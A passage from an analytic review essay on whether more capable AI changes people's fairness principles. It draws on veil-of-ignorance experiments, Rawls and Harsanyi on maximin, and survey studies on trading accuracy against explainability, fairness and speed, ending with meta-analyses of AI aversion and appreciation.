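Participants in the harvesting study couldn't choose a principle with a guaranteed minimum, and Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing such "hybrid" principles. The best evidence on them comes from experiments on income distribution. For the experiments collected in *Choosing Justice*, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) recruited students in Canada, the United States and Poland and put them in groups of five. Each group discussed the options, for about 25 minutes on average, and had to choose a principle before its members knew which of five income classes they would be in. They could maximise the lowest income, maximise the average, maximise the average above a guaranteed minimum, or maximise the average while limiting the gap between top and bottom. In the early practice rounds, participants received $1 in real money for every $10,000 of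 yearly income.

Of the 81 groups that settled on a principle, 78% chose a floor. Ten groups chose to maximize the average, and one chose to maximize the minimum, the principle closest to Rawls's. One student wanted everyone to have "the basic things" and added, "After that I don't really care."

The group discussions strengthened a view many students already held. When students first read about the four principles, 57% ranked the floor first and 10% the highest minimum. After the group decision, 70% ranked the floor first. None of the variants let students choose while knowing their income class, so the experiments can't show how much of the floor's popularity was due to the veil.

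These results make it doubtful that the people who chose the prioritarian principle for an AI assistant wanted to help the worst-off without limit. Some of them may have preferred a floor. A weak assistant would go to the poor fields under either rule, but a strong one would act in nearly opposite ways under the two. If support for the prioritarian principle fell as k rose, that might be because some people had wanted a floor all along.

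The finding is hard to carry over to AI. Many of the students defended a floor without a ceiling by arguing that people need a reason to work and deserve to keep what they earn, but neither argument applies well to trees that an AI collects. In the example, an assistant following the maximising principle at k = 60 collects 120 of the 144 trees, and nobody's willingness to work depends on who gets them. As AI does more of the production, people may therefore want a higher floor than the students did, or something closer to equality. Ownership could have the opposite effect if one member of the group had paid for the assistant.

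The other difficulty is the level of the floor. In North America the average floor was between about $10,300 and $11,300 a year, a little above the $10,000 that Frohlich and Oppenheimer treat as a hypothetical poverty line. In Poland it was about $19,700. Frohlich and Oppenheimer argue that the fair amount depends on a society's circumstances, so people in China would set a lower floor than Americans but agree that one is needed. By the same reasoning, people with a very productive AI might keep the principle and raise the floor. Two groups in Maryland tied their floor to the average income instead of naming a sum.

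Frohlich and Oppenheimer also tried to make the stakes feel higher. In some sessions they widened the range of incomes in the practice rounds, and in others they credited students with $40 that they could then lose. Neither change significantly affected the level of the floor, but each comparison had only three to seven groups on each side, too few to rule out a sizeable effect. Widening the range of incomes also differs from giving a group far more to share.

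### When it makes sense to look only at the worst outcome

Rawls thought maximin a poor rule for most choices under uncertainty, whereas the worked example treats it as a fixed habit. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) names three features of a situation that make maximin plausible: people cannot know how likely the various outcomes are, or can only guess; they care little about what they might gain above the minimum that maximin secures; and the alternatives could leave them with something they can hardly accept. The case for maximin is strongest when all three hold to a high degree.

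In the tree harvest the first condition fails at every k, because each player has a one-in-four chance of each field.

A stronger AI affects the second condition in two opposite ways. The minimum that the prioritarian principle secures rises from 4 trees at k = 4 to 8 at k = 12, and people with a comfortable minimum may have little interest in more. But the amount they might be giving up also grows, to 60 trees for someone in a rich field at k = 60 and r = 2. According to *Minimizing Maximin*, Rawls needs to show here that goods quickly lose value above a certain floor and that only maximin guarantees that floor.

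Whether the third condition holds depends on what a harvest of 2 trees, the lowest under the maximising principle, means for the person who gets it. If it means going hungry, the condition holds however strong the assistant is. In the harvesting study, the worst outcome was a smaller bonus, which hardly anyone would call unacceptable. Rawls's theory assumes moderate scarcity, in which there is enough for everyone's basic needs but not for everything people want. Even a very capable AI may not end scarcity for everyone, so the choice of principle can still matter. At k = 1,000 and r = 2, the maximising principle gives the rich fields over 1,000 trees each and leaves the poor ones with 2 and 4.

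A floor rule weakens the case for maximin, because it also rules out the outcomes people can't accept. Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote the philosopher R. M. Hare, who thought Rawls's arguments really support insurance against calamity. People insure their houses because losing one would be a disaster, but they don't sacrifice everything else to make their worst possible year as good as it can be. In the paperback introduction to *Political Liberalism*, Rawls later accepted that a principle with a guaranteed minimum was a reasonable conception of justice, though he still preferred his own.

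*Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi, 1975) argues against the maximin rule. Harsanyi's example is a New Yorker with two job offers, a dull and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so someone following maximin would stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is. Someone who lived by the rule could never cross a street. In Harsanyi's view, people who follow maximin in effect estimate that the worst outcome is almost certain, and nothing justifies that estimate.

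Harsanyi allowed that maximin sometimes gives sensible advice, but only where maximising expected utility gives nearly the same advice. An example from Rawls's book fits this claim rather well. Rawls compares three decisions, each with three possible results. The first could lose $700 or gain $800 or $1,200, the second could lose $800 or gain $700 or $1,400, and the third would gain $500, $600 or $800. The third is best under maximin because its worst result is better than the worst result of either other decision. It also has the highest average if the results are equally likely, at about $633 against $433 for each of the others.

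Rawls recognizes that maximin runs into trouble when the numbers become extreme. He considers a choice between an option that yields either 0 or n and another that yields either 1/n or 1. Maximin always picks the second, because 1/n is more than 0, but this becomes harder to defend as n grows. He also admits it seems odd that the justice of a billion-dollar gain for the better-off should depend on whether the poorest lose a penny. He answers in part that the principle isn't meant for such abstract possibilities, since social justice isn't about handing out arbitrary amounts of something. Whatever its merits for social institutions, this reply doesn't help much with an AI assistant whose whole job is to decide where the next unit of effort goes.

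Harsanyi's other counterexamples show that the prioritarian principle becomes hard to defend when r is large. A doctor has enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. The principle of helping the worst-off gives the drug to the cancer patient, while Harsanyi would give it to the patient who would recover fully. His objection depends on how much more good the dose does for one patient than for the other, and not on the amount available, since there is only one dose. Similarly, in the harvest, giving up 60 trees so that nobody has fewer than 8 doesn't seem absurd when k = 60 and r = 2. With r = 1,000, the group would give up nearly 60,000 trees for the same purpose, and Harsanyi's objection would be much harder to answer.

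The argument about probabilities may not settle the choice between the worst-off and the total. Gustafsson (2018) argues in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* that people would reject Rawls's principle even if they had no probabilities to work with. And a chooser with logarithmic utility who accepts everything Harsanyi says about probabilities will still side with the worst-off at r = 2.

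### What people give up when they know their place

So far every chooser has been behind the veil. When players know their field, a stronger AI increases the number of trees they give up by choosing the principle that favours others. A player in a rich field who chooses the prioritarian principle gives up rk/2 trees. With r = 2, that is 4 trees at k = 4 and 60 at k = 60. A player in a poor field who chooses the maximising principle gives up k/2 trees, or 30 at k = 60. If self-interest has any influence, people who know their field should therefore divide more sharply as k grows. People behind the veil don't know which principle would benefit them, so the veil may have a larger effect when the AI is stronger.

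The gap between the veil and control groups can grow only so far, because the two halves of the control group move in opposite directions. Suppose 75% of people behind the veil choose the prioritarian principle. With a weak AI, 80% of control participants in poor fields and 50% of those in rich fields might also choose it, which averages 65%, 10 points below the veil group. With a strong AI, the shares might be 90% and 20%, which average 55%, so the gap doubles to 20 points. Even if everyone in the control group followed their own interest, half of them would still choose the prioritarian principle, so the gap could not exceed 25 points. Detecting an interaction of this size takes a large sample.

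The prediction also assumes that a stronger AI doesn't change people's choices behind the veil. If they moved towards the maximising principle, as the logarithmic chooser does at r = 3.2, the gap could stay the same or shrink. And it assumes that more trees mean more money. If researchers made the AI stronger but kept the maximum bonus at £1.50, each tree would be worth less and the temptation to be selfish might not grow.

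A stronger AI should also weaken reflective endorsement of the prioritarian principle, because someone who keeps the principle after moving to a rich field turns down a larger gain. Fewer people would probably keep it than the 66% in the second harvesting study, at least if they played the second round for real money.

### Dangers that everyone shares

A very capable AI could also do damage that harms everyone. Suppose the assistant has some chance of wrecking all four fields, and the chance is the same under either principle. Everyone then faces the same danger whichever field they hold, so nobody has a position to favour and the veil has no bias to correct. If researchers found that the veil had no effect on support for a rule such as "stop whenever you might destroy the whole harvest", they would have no reason to think it had failed.

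Such a danger also means that maximin can't rank the two principles, because the worst outcome under both is that everyone has zero trees. Some philosophers prefer a version of Rawls's principle that breaks ties by comparing the second worst-off person, then the third, as *Original position arguments* explains. That doesn't help when all four players have nothing. Someone who averages harvests would rank the principles as before, since the risk shrinks both averages by the same proportion.

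The decision rules can be applied to whether to use the assistant at all, which is a question of AI policy, but not many people would accept either result. The worst harvest is 2 trees without the assistant and zero with it, so under maximin it should stay switched off even if the chance of disaster is one in a billion, as in Harsanyi's Chicago flight example. Averaging trees has the opposite problem. With k = 60, r = 2 and the maximising principle, the assistant raises the total from 24 to 144, so a person who counts only trees would accept a five-in-six chance of losing everything. If losing everything meant starvation, a sensible measure of welfare would have to count it as far worse than losing a few trees.

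A player's position still matters if everyone shares the danger but only some benefit. Under the maximising principle, the player in the poorest field has 2 trees with or without the assistant, so has no reason to risk anything for it. The player in the richest field goes from 10 trees to 70 and may want to take the risk. The veil would make both players consider the risk as someone who could end up in either field. It becomes irrelevant only when the danger and the gains affect everyone in the same way.

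Even then people would disagree, because the veil doesn't hide their temperament. Davidson (2024) argues in *Cultural theory and political philosophy* that when nobody knows the possible outcomes or their probabilities, people fill the gap with optimism, pessimism or trust in experts. The article deals mainly with climate change and other environmental risks, and presents no new data. Davidson thinks Rawls's second and third conditions express pessimism, since the second gives little weight to what people could gain and the third emphasizes what they could lose. Davidson likewise criticizes Harsanyi for being overconfident that people can calculate the best choice when they know so little.

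General attitudes to risk predicted little in the harvesting study, but those players knew their odds and faced no danger. Risk attitudes could matter much more with an AI that might ruin everyone, when there is no agreed estimate of how likely that is. Rawls tried to keep these attitudes from affecting the choice by stipulating that people behind the veil don't know whether they are optimists or pessimists. Davidson replies that nobody can set such a tendency aside. An experimenter can keep participants from knowing which field they will get, but cautious people will still choose cautiously.

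## Accuracy against explanation and equal treatment

The assistant in the harvesting game never made a mistake, so nobody had to say what they would give up for greater accuracy. Outside the game, people often face that choice. A hospital may have to choose between a program that reads scans very accurately but can't explain its conclusions and a simpler one that can explain them but misses more tumours. A bank may find that its most accurate lending program wrongly refuses more women than men. If people stop asking for explanation or equal treatment as AI becomes more accurate, its greater capability may have changed their principles, or they may have kept the same principles and chosen differently. Most of the research doesn't separate the two.

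### A changed principle or a changed price

Suppose a patient, Maria, would give up as much as 8 percentage points of accuracy for a program that can explain its diagnoses. At the moment, the program that explains its diagnoses is right 70% of the time and the opaque one 75%, so she chooses the first. Some years later the figures are 80% and 95%, and she chooses the opaque program because the gap is now 15 points. Maria applied the same rule both times ("explain your decisions unless that lowers accuracy by more than 8 points"), and her choice changed only because the gap in accuracy grew.

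If the later programs had been 90% and 95% accurate, the gap between them would still have been 5 points. If Maria had then chosen the opaque program, the higher accuracy of both programs would have changed her rule. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to raise the accuracy of both programs while keeping the gap the same.

How people measure the loss of accuracy also matters. Going from 75% to 70% accuracy raises errors from 25 to 30 in every 100 cases, a 20% increase. Going from 95% to 90% doubles them, from 5 to 10. Someone who always accepts up to 50% more errors to get an explanation would choose the explainable program in the first case and the opaque one in the second, without any change of principle.

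### Explanation

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies conducted between 2019 and 2021 with 2,475 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. It defines an AI as explainable if people can understand, in non-technical terms, how it reaches a decision. In most of the studies, participants rated how important explainability was for various uses of AI, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely").

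People valued explanation, but how much depended on the use. The median rating was 5 for reviewing parole cases, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures. Across all uses, the average rating was about 3.7 in representative samples from both countries.

Study 1A also tested autonomy. Half of its 170 participants read about systems that made recommendations to a person, and the other half about systems that decided on a person's behalf. The median rating was 4 in both groups, and the difference was not significant. The odds of a higher rating were 1.23 times as high for systems that decide (95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.67), so autonomy could still have a moderate effect. The two descriptions were also very similar. In the medical example, one AI "recommends" to a doctor what disease a patient might have, while the other "establishes" it on the doctor's behalf, so participants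 may have pictured a doctor checking the result either way.

In Study 3A, a representative sample of 261 Americans considered five uses of AI, including allocating vaccines and making hiring decisions. For each use, they rated how important explanation was for four models that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. The ratings fell slightly as accuracy rose, but the average was at least 3.72 at every level. Participants saw the four models side by side and were told they could rate them differently. Since they hardly did, accuracy probably has little effect on how much people value explanation, at least between 60% and 90%. But participants didn't have to give anything up to rate explanation highly. Someone who rates it at 4 for every model might still give it up for a small gain in accuracy.

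Participants in studies 3B and 3C had to trade accuracy against explainability by moving a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one with the opposite qualities. On average they leaned slightly towards accuracy, both in study 3B, with 112 people, and in study 3C, with a representative sample of 1,344. In both studies the average was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so the differences between people were much larger than the overall lean towards accuracy.

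Participants leaned further towards accuracy when the stakes were high, as with a deadly flu instead of a mild one, and when the resource was scarce, as with a limited supply of vaccine. These effects are very small, although they are the findings people most often take from the paper. In study 3C, where each participant saw only one combination of stakes and scarcity, the standardised effect was 0.06 for stakes and 0.03 for scarcity. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. The effects were about twice as large or more in study 3B, where each participant could compare all four combinations. In a further study that never mentioned how stakes and scarcity might vary, the effect of scarcity was not statistically significant.

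In study 2, high stakes and scarcity had also made people rate explanation as more important. This is compatible with people choosing accuracy over explanation when they can't have both. When lives are at risk, people may care more about understanding a decision, but their concern for getting it right may increase even more. More capable AI will probably make more of these decisions, so capability could affect what people choose by changing where they use AI, even if accuracy itself has no effect on their principles.

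The slider had no numbers on it, so it can't show how many points of accuracy people would give up for an explanation. Nussberger and colleagues also point out that they defined accuracy in terms of making fewer mistakes, which may have made it sound more attractive.

### Medicine and other settings

People seem more willing to accept an AI system that doesn't explain its decisions when a doctor uses it than when an employer or a court does. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021) describes two citizens' juries in the United Kingdom, each with 18 members who met for five days. The jurors considered three AI systems with different levels of accuracy and explainability, in two healthcare scenarios and two others. They favoured accuracy in healthcare but gave explanation at least as much weight in the other scenarios.

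Jurors who preferred accuracy cited efficiency and what a correct decision could do for individuals and society. Those who preferred explanation said it helps people learn and improve, and find and correct biases. They thought explanations were crucial to fairness in criminal justice but less so elsewhere. The votes of only 36 jurors are a weak guide to public opinion, but they do show that people can still prefer accuracy in medicine after days of discussion.

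A larger experiment found a similar difference. Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025), in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, asked 468 people, most of them in the UK, to choose a system on behalf of an organisation. The most transparent system was right 75% of the time, the middle one 85% and the least transparent 95%. Each participant chose a system for one of four purposes: diagnosing an eye disease, screening job applicants, scoring loan applicants or selecting offenders for a rehabilitation programme. Participants favoured accuracy more in medicine than in the other three areas. Their choices did not depend on whether the researchers described the systems by their accuracy or their error rates, or on whether participants expected to have to justify their decision.

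Since the three systems were equally accurate in every setting, choosing transparency meant giving up the same amount of accuracy in each, so the difference must come from how much people valued transparency. One explanation Hunsicker and colleagues discuss is that patients may not expect to understand even a transparent diagnosis, whereas people do expect reasons from an employer or a lender. If so, the public may have a single principle, such as "explain decisions when people could use the explanation to challenge them", that leads to different choices in a clinic and a courtroom.

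### Equal treatment and equal results

Accuracy can also conflict with equality between groups. Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, give the example of a bank whose program approves anyone with an estimated chance of repayment above 55%. The program ignores which group an applicant belongs to, but one group has lower estimated chances overall, so the program approves 60% of that group's creditworthy applicants and 83% of the other's. If the bank lowers the threshold to 30% for everyone, the disadvantaged group's approval rate among creditworthy applicants rises to 80%, but the program's overall accuracy falls from 70% to 55%. If the bank lowers the threshold only for the disadvantaged group, accuracy is 65%, but the bank then applies different rules to different people.

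The researchers call the original program an "equal treatment" algorithm and a version adjusted to give both groups similar results an "equal impact" algorithm. In their experiments, choosing equal impact always means giving up some accuracy.

In their main conjoint experiment, 1,975 Americans each made 12 choices between the two kinds of algorithm in lending, insurance and healthcare. The experiment varied the accuracy of the equal treatment algorithm (70%, 80% or 90%) separately from the accuracy lost by switching to equal impact (5, 10 or 20 points), as Maria's case requires. The size of this loss had a large effect on people's choices, while the accuracy of the equal treatment algorithm had hardly any.

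People chose equal impact in 65% of cases when it lowered accuracy by 5 points, and in 39% when it lowered accuracy by 20. They chose it in 52% of cases when the equal treatment algorithm was 70% accurate, compared with 55% at 80% accuracy and 54% at 90%. Higher accuracy therefore moved choices by about 3 points towards equal impact, the opposite of what we would expect if more accurate AI made people care less about equality. Even this small difference may arise because lowering accuracy by 20 points from 70% leaves an equal impact algorithm that is right only half the time, and few people would want to decide loans by something like a coin toss.

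This is the best evidence that the accuracy given up for a principle can change while the principle stays the same, but it has gaps. The 3-point figure averages over all the amounts of accuracy given up, so it could hide a larger effect at one amount that the others cancel out. The result is also evidence against the idea that people judge lost accuracy by the proportional increase in errors. Giving up 10 points doubles the errors at 90% accuracy but raises them by a third at 70%. People who cared about the proportion should therefore have rejected equal impact more often at 90%, and they didn't.

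Because percentages can be hard to picture, Mourali and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 594 people, that used numbers of loan applicants instead. This time, the equal treatment algorithm was always right for 90 applicants out of 100. The table shows how often people in each experiment chose equal impact. The figures for the second experiment come from a statistical model.

| Accuracy lost by choosing equal impact | First experiment | Second experiment |
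|---|---|---|
| 2 points | not tested | 83% |
| 5 points | 65% | 68% |
| 10 points | 56% | 38% |
| 15 points | not tested | 15% |
| 20 points | 39% | left out because of a misprint |

People's choices depended on the size of the benefit as well as on what they had to give up for it. In the second experiment, 29% chose equal impact when equal treatment put women at a 4-point disadvantage, and 73% did when the disadvantage was 20 points.

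Politics mattered far more here than in the tree harvest. In the first experiment, Democrats had a 66% probability of choosing equal impact and Republicans 33%. Both groups became less likely to choose it, to a similar degree, when it meant giving up more accuracy. People with quite different views about equality can therefore move in the same direction when AI improves, if the improvement changes how much accuracy they must give up for equality.

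### When hardly anyone pays for fairness

Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, found much less support for equality. They gave each of 777 people in the United States a scenario about one of four topics: prison sentencing, mortgages, health insurance or hiring. When fairness competed with accuracy, 80% of participants in the prison scenario chose one of the two options that put accuracy first, as did 78% for insurance, 75% for mortgages and 68% for hiring. The differences between the scenarios were not significant.

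Two features of the first experiment by Mourali and colleagues help explain why its roughly even split differs from these results. First, to remove all bias, participants had to accept a "highly incorrect" result, which is a much greater loss than 5 or 10 points of accuracy. Second, the bias was mild, since the AI favoured people with brown hair. The researchers wrote of "favouring" one group to avoid words with negative connotations, and some participants answered that favouring one group was better than marginalising another. A preference for people with brown hair has no history of discrimination behind it, so these answers are little evidence of how much bias people would accept against women or ethnic minorities.

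Many participants thought that a wrong sentence or interest rate was itself unfair to the person who received it, so they didn't see accuracy and fairness as opposites. One was willing to accept bias because "at least the algorithm provides correct [result] to everyone else". For people who think this way, choosing accuracy is a way of being fair to as many people as possible.

The same study set fairness against the privacy of the people whose records trained the system, because protecting their privacy could make the system more biased. Answers differed significantly between scenarios. Most participants put fairness first in hiring (76%) and prison sentencing (63%), but 60% put privacy first for mortgages, and a smaller majority did so for insurance. The private information was a criminal record in the hiring scenario, wealth in the prison one, membership of a minority for mortgages and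 mental health problems for insurance. Some participants thought an employer ought to know about a criminal record. Participants may therefore have held the same view throughout about which facts deserve protection, and answered differently because the facts differed.

An older survey shows that an option labelled "equal" can fail the people it seems to protect. In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) asked people which of three algorithms was the most ethically desirable.

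| Algorithm | Overall accuracy | Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 94% | 89% | 99% |
| Middle | 91% | 90% | 92% |
| Most equal | 86% | 86% | 86% |

People gave accuracy more weight when the algorithm predicted skin cancer than when it predicted the severity of flu, and more when it affected jail time than when it affected bail. Srivastava and colleagues describe this as a choice between accuracy and equality, which differs from a choice between maximizing the total and helping the worst-off. The first algorithm is less accurate for women than for men, but the most equal one is even less accurate for women, because it achieves equality by making more mistakes about everybody. A maximin chooser would pick the middle algorithm, where the lowest accuracy is 90%. Someone who rejects the most equal algorithm when lives are at stake may be doing so partly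 for the women's sake, so the survey can't show that high stakes weaken support for the prioritarian principle.

### Whether AI faces a standard of its own

If people had special principles for AI, we would expect them to judge an algorithm and a human differently for the same mistakes. *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers* (Bansak and Paulson, 2024) tested this in a conjoint experiment with about 9,000 Americans. Each participant compared ten pairs of decision-makers. Each decision-maker was a human or an algorithm that decided which defendants to release before trial or which applicants should get a loan.

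In the court scenario, participants saw the rate of crime by defendants whom each decider had mistakenly released, and the shares of white and of minority defendants whom the decider had wrongly kept in jail. The gap between the two shares measured unfairness. Participants had read that such a gap raises concerns about discrimination, but they had to work out its size themselves.

A crime rate 10 points lower raised a decider's chance of being chosen by about 11 points. Cutting wrongful detention by 10 points raised it by about 8 points when the cut was for minority defendants and 6 when it was for white defendants. Narrowing the gap between the two groups by 10 points raised it by only about 2. The effects ranked in the same order for loans. On average, people valued closing a 20-point gap about as much as cutting wrongful detention by 3 points in both groups.

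Fairness may have mattered more to participants than the last figure suggests. The profiles didn't display the gap, so some participants may have overlooked it, although those who took longer over the survey or had a degree gave it no more weight. Participants also cared more about mistakes that harmed minority defendants. The measure of unfairness doesn't capture this extra concern, which is closer to giving priority to a disadvantaged group than to wanting equal error rates. It was strongest among Democrats and nonwhite participants, and absent among Republicans.

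These weights were about the same for humans and algorithms. When a human and an algorithm competed directly, a given change in any of the figures had virtually the same effect for both. Error rates counted slightly less when participants compared two algorithms than when they compared two humans, but the gap between the groups counted about the same. Participants preferred human deciders on average, but that preference concerns whether to let AI decide at all. In an extended abstract of the study, Bansak and Paulson conclude that there is no evidence that people hold algorithms to "a fundamentally different set of standards".

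This is good evidence against a separate standard for AI as such, but much weaker evidence about the effect of capability. Human and algorithmic deciders had figures from the same ranges, so the algorithms were no better on average than the judges and bank managers. No participant judged an algorithm far more accurate than any human. People might apply the same standard to a judge and to an algorithm that performs like one, but a different standard to an algorithm that almost never makes mistakes.

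### Aims that people endorse when nothing is at stake

Fairness tends to look more popular when people don't have to give anything up for it. When Bansak and Paulson asked participants directly about their priorities for the courts, 26% put fairness first and 20% put avoiding wrongful detention first. But in participants' actual choices, avoiding wrongful detention counted for much more. They may have supported fairness more in principle than in practice, or given the answer they thought they ought to give.

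The same caution applies to Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025). In March 2024, they asked 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans to rate, from 1 to 7, how important four aims were to them when choosing an AI service. The table gives the average ratings.

| Aim | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and reliable results | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| Preventing illegal, dangerous or harmful content | 5.7 | 5.3 |
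| Reducing bias | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| Promoting positive values and an ideal picture of society | 4.6 | 4.4 |

People in both countries gave lower ratings to the aims that involve contested values. But they could rate all four aims highly, so the survey can't show which they would give up if the aims conflicted. People who used AI more rated every aim as more important, and the link was strongest for promoting positive values. If using AI causes this, attitudes could change as AI improves and more people use it, but a survey taken at one point in time can't show the cause.

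### Speed as the thing to be gained

An AI can also become more productive but less accurate. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) asked people in the US and the UK about an AI that would decide benefit claims faster than public servants but wrongly reject more of them. For each week saved, US respondents would accept a loss of 2.4 percentage points in accuracy, and UK respondents would accept a loss of 5 points.

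The British group accepted a loss of 5 points of accuracy for each week saved, about twice the American group's 2.4, but a week was a larger share of the British wait. Public servants would take four weeks to decide in the British version and eight in the American one, so saving a week cut the wait by 25% and 12.5% respectively. Both groups therefore accepted about 0.2 points of lost accuracy for each 1% of time saved (5 ÷ 25 and 2.4 ÷ 12.5). The match may be partly luck, since the countries and benefits differed, but it shows that a difference in the offer can easily look like a difference in values.

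In a third study, with 800 Americans, people who claim benefits gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did, while the two groups cared about accuracy to a similar degree. In the British study, non-claimants also overestimated how willing claimants would be to let the AI decide, even when they could earn money by guessing correctly. Someone behind the veil of ignorance has to imagine being a claimant, and non-claimants seem to get this wrong.

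### Which studies can tell the two apart

Most of these studies were not about rising capability, and few of them can separate a new price from a new principle.

| Study | Can it show the effect of a new price? | Can it show a change of principle as accuracy rises? |
|---|---|---|
| Nussberger and colleagues, study 3A | No, explanation cost nothing | Partly, through ratings |
| Nussberger and colleagues, studies 3B and 3C | No, everyone had the same slider | No |
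| Mourali and colleagues, first experiment | Yes | Yes, from 70% to 90% |
| Mourali and colleagues, second experiment | Yes | No, the better algorithm stayed at 90% |
| Bansak and Paulson | Yes | No, but it can show a separate standard for AI |
| Hunsicker and colleagues, Srivastava and colleagues and the citizens' juries | No, the options were fixed | No, but they can show differences between settings |
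| Bosri and colleagues | No, the options were fixed | No, but it can show differences between settings |
| Dong and colleagues | Yes, for speed | No |
| Jungherr and Rauchfleisch | No | No |

The two studies that can detect a change of principle found almost none, but the highest accuracy in both was 90%. Across all the experiments, the highest overall accuracy stated as a number was 95%.

Above that level, the accuracy people give up for explanation or equality has to shrink, at least in percentage points. If a program that explains itself is right 97% of the time, one that doesn't can be at most 3 points more accurate. In the second experiment by Mourali and colleagues, 83% chose equal impact when it lowered accuracy by 2 points. People who keep their present principles might therefore insist on explanation and equality more often as AI improves, provided that the explainable and equal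 versions improve too.

The prediction reverses if people count errors. A program that is right 99% of the time is less than one percentage point worse than one that is right 99.9% of the time, but it makes ten times as many mistakes. In a health service that reads a million scans a year, that means 10,000 wrong readings instead of 1,000. People counted in points rather than proportions when choosing between 70% and 90%, but they might not when 9,000 more patients would get a wrong reading.

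## When people let AI decide, and the moral rules they expect it to follow

Whether an AI should decide is a separate question from which rule it should follow. A patient who wants a human surgeon to decide whether to operate can still say what a surgical program should aim for if the hospital uses one anyway. Psychologists have studied the first question far more than the second. A machine's ability clearly affects whether people want it to decide, but it is much less clear that it affects which rule they want it to follow.

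### Where people prefer AI to a human

In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people forgive an algorithm's mistakes less easily than a person's. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore found that people preferred an algorithm's advice to other people's. Researchers now call these reactions AI aversion and AI appreciation.

In *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), Qin, Lu and colleagues try to reconcile the two by proposing that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than humans at the task and see no need for personal treatment. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives examples. People tend to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales or judging which period a painting comes from. They resist it for diagnosing skin cancer, even though AI does at least as well as doctors, because they want someone to consider their individual case. They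 also resist letting AI run an experiment with human participants, a task that needs little personal treatment but that AI had not yet been shown to do well.

To test the idea, the researchers combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They measured preference with Cohen's d, the gap between the average response to AI and the average response to humans, in standard deviations. A positive d means people preferred AI. It was 0.27 where both conditions held and averaged −0.50 everywhere else. If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of an AI is more favourable than a randomly chosen rating of a human about 58% of the time in the first case and 36% in the second.

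The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives separate figures for all four combinations. Those below leave out eight extreme results.

| | Personal treatment unnecessary | Personal treatment needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI seen as more capable than humans | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI not seen as more capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

When AI seems more capable than humans, the effect size d is 0.74 higher for impersonal tasks but no higher for personal ones. When the researchers split the tasks at the median rating instead, the difference was 0.90 for impersonal tasks and 0.04 for personal ones. The effect of capability therefore appears to depend on whether a task calls for personal treatment, so a better AI might make people more willing to accept AI for sales forecasts but not for therapy.

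Qin and colleagues didn't test this interaction because their theory predicts where people prefer AI, not how much capability matters in each case. In a hypothetical example from their supplement, d is 0.2 and −0.2 in the top row of the table and −0.2 and −0.6 in the bottom row. The theory would then be right, even though capability would add 0.4 in both columns.

Emotion doesn't seem to block the effect of capability in the same way. When the researchers sorted tasks by how much they involve emotions, d was about 0.6 to 0.7 higher for capable AI in both emotional and unemotional tasks. People may instead resist having a machine treat them like everybody else. Lu says in MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) that people feel AI "can't grasp their personal situations". If so, personal treatment is partly a matter of capability too, since people might change their minds if they came to believe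 an AI understood their circumstances.

### Whose view of capability the ratings measure

A group of coders, not the participants, rated each of 93 kinds of decision, such as diagnosing cancer, for how capable AI is compared with humans and how much personal treatment the decision needs. The advantage of using coders is that they had no answers of their own to justify, whereas participants who dislike an AI may call it incompetent to justify their dislike.

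But the coders rated tasks rather than particular systems, so a cancer-diagnosis program that misses half of all tumours would get the same rating as one that misses hardly any. Tasks also differ in many ways besides AI's ability at them. A sales forecast can eventually be checked against actual sales, and a wrong one won't kill anyone, whereas therapy has no right answer that everyone will eventually see, and a mistake can be fatal. The ratings can therefore show that people accept AI more readily for the kinds of task at which it seems strong, but not how acceptance would change if one AI became better at one task.

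The coders may also see a task differently from the participants. MIT Sloan points out that a recruiter may consider CV screening impersonal while the applicants consider it very personal. The studies appeared between 2000 and 2022, and coders rating the oldest tasks two decades later may credit AI with abilities that nobody expected at the time. One study from 2001, for example, compared film and book tips from websites with tips from friends. All the studies appeared before people had much experience of chatbots such as ChatGPT.

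### Two other reviews of the same field

Another meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), covers two decades of experiments on consumers. In *From Tools to Agents*, also a meta-analysis, Li, Lai and Wang (2025) ask whether people judge AI as a tool, by how useful and easy to use it is, or as an agent, by whether they trust it and keep control.

| Review | Results combined | Participants | Average d | Change over time |
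|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | 442 | 82,078 | 0.27 or −0.50, depending on the task | Studies end in 2022 |
| Zehnle and colleagues | 440 | 76,142 | −0.21 | Aversion close to zero in the most recent years |
| Li and colleagues | 287 | 119,358 | −0.15 | Acceptance rises by about 0.02 a year |

The averages are small and depend heavily on which tasks researchers studied. More experiments on dating advice would lower them, and more on stock forecasts would raise them. The three reviews probably also share many experiments, so they don't independently confirm each other.

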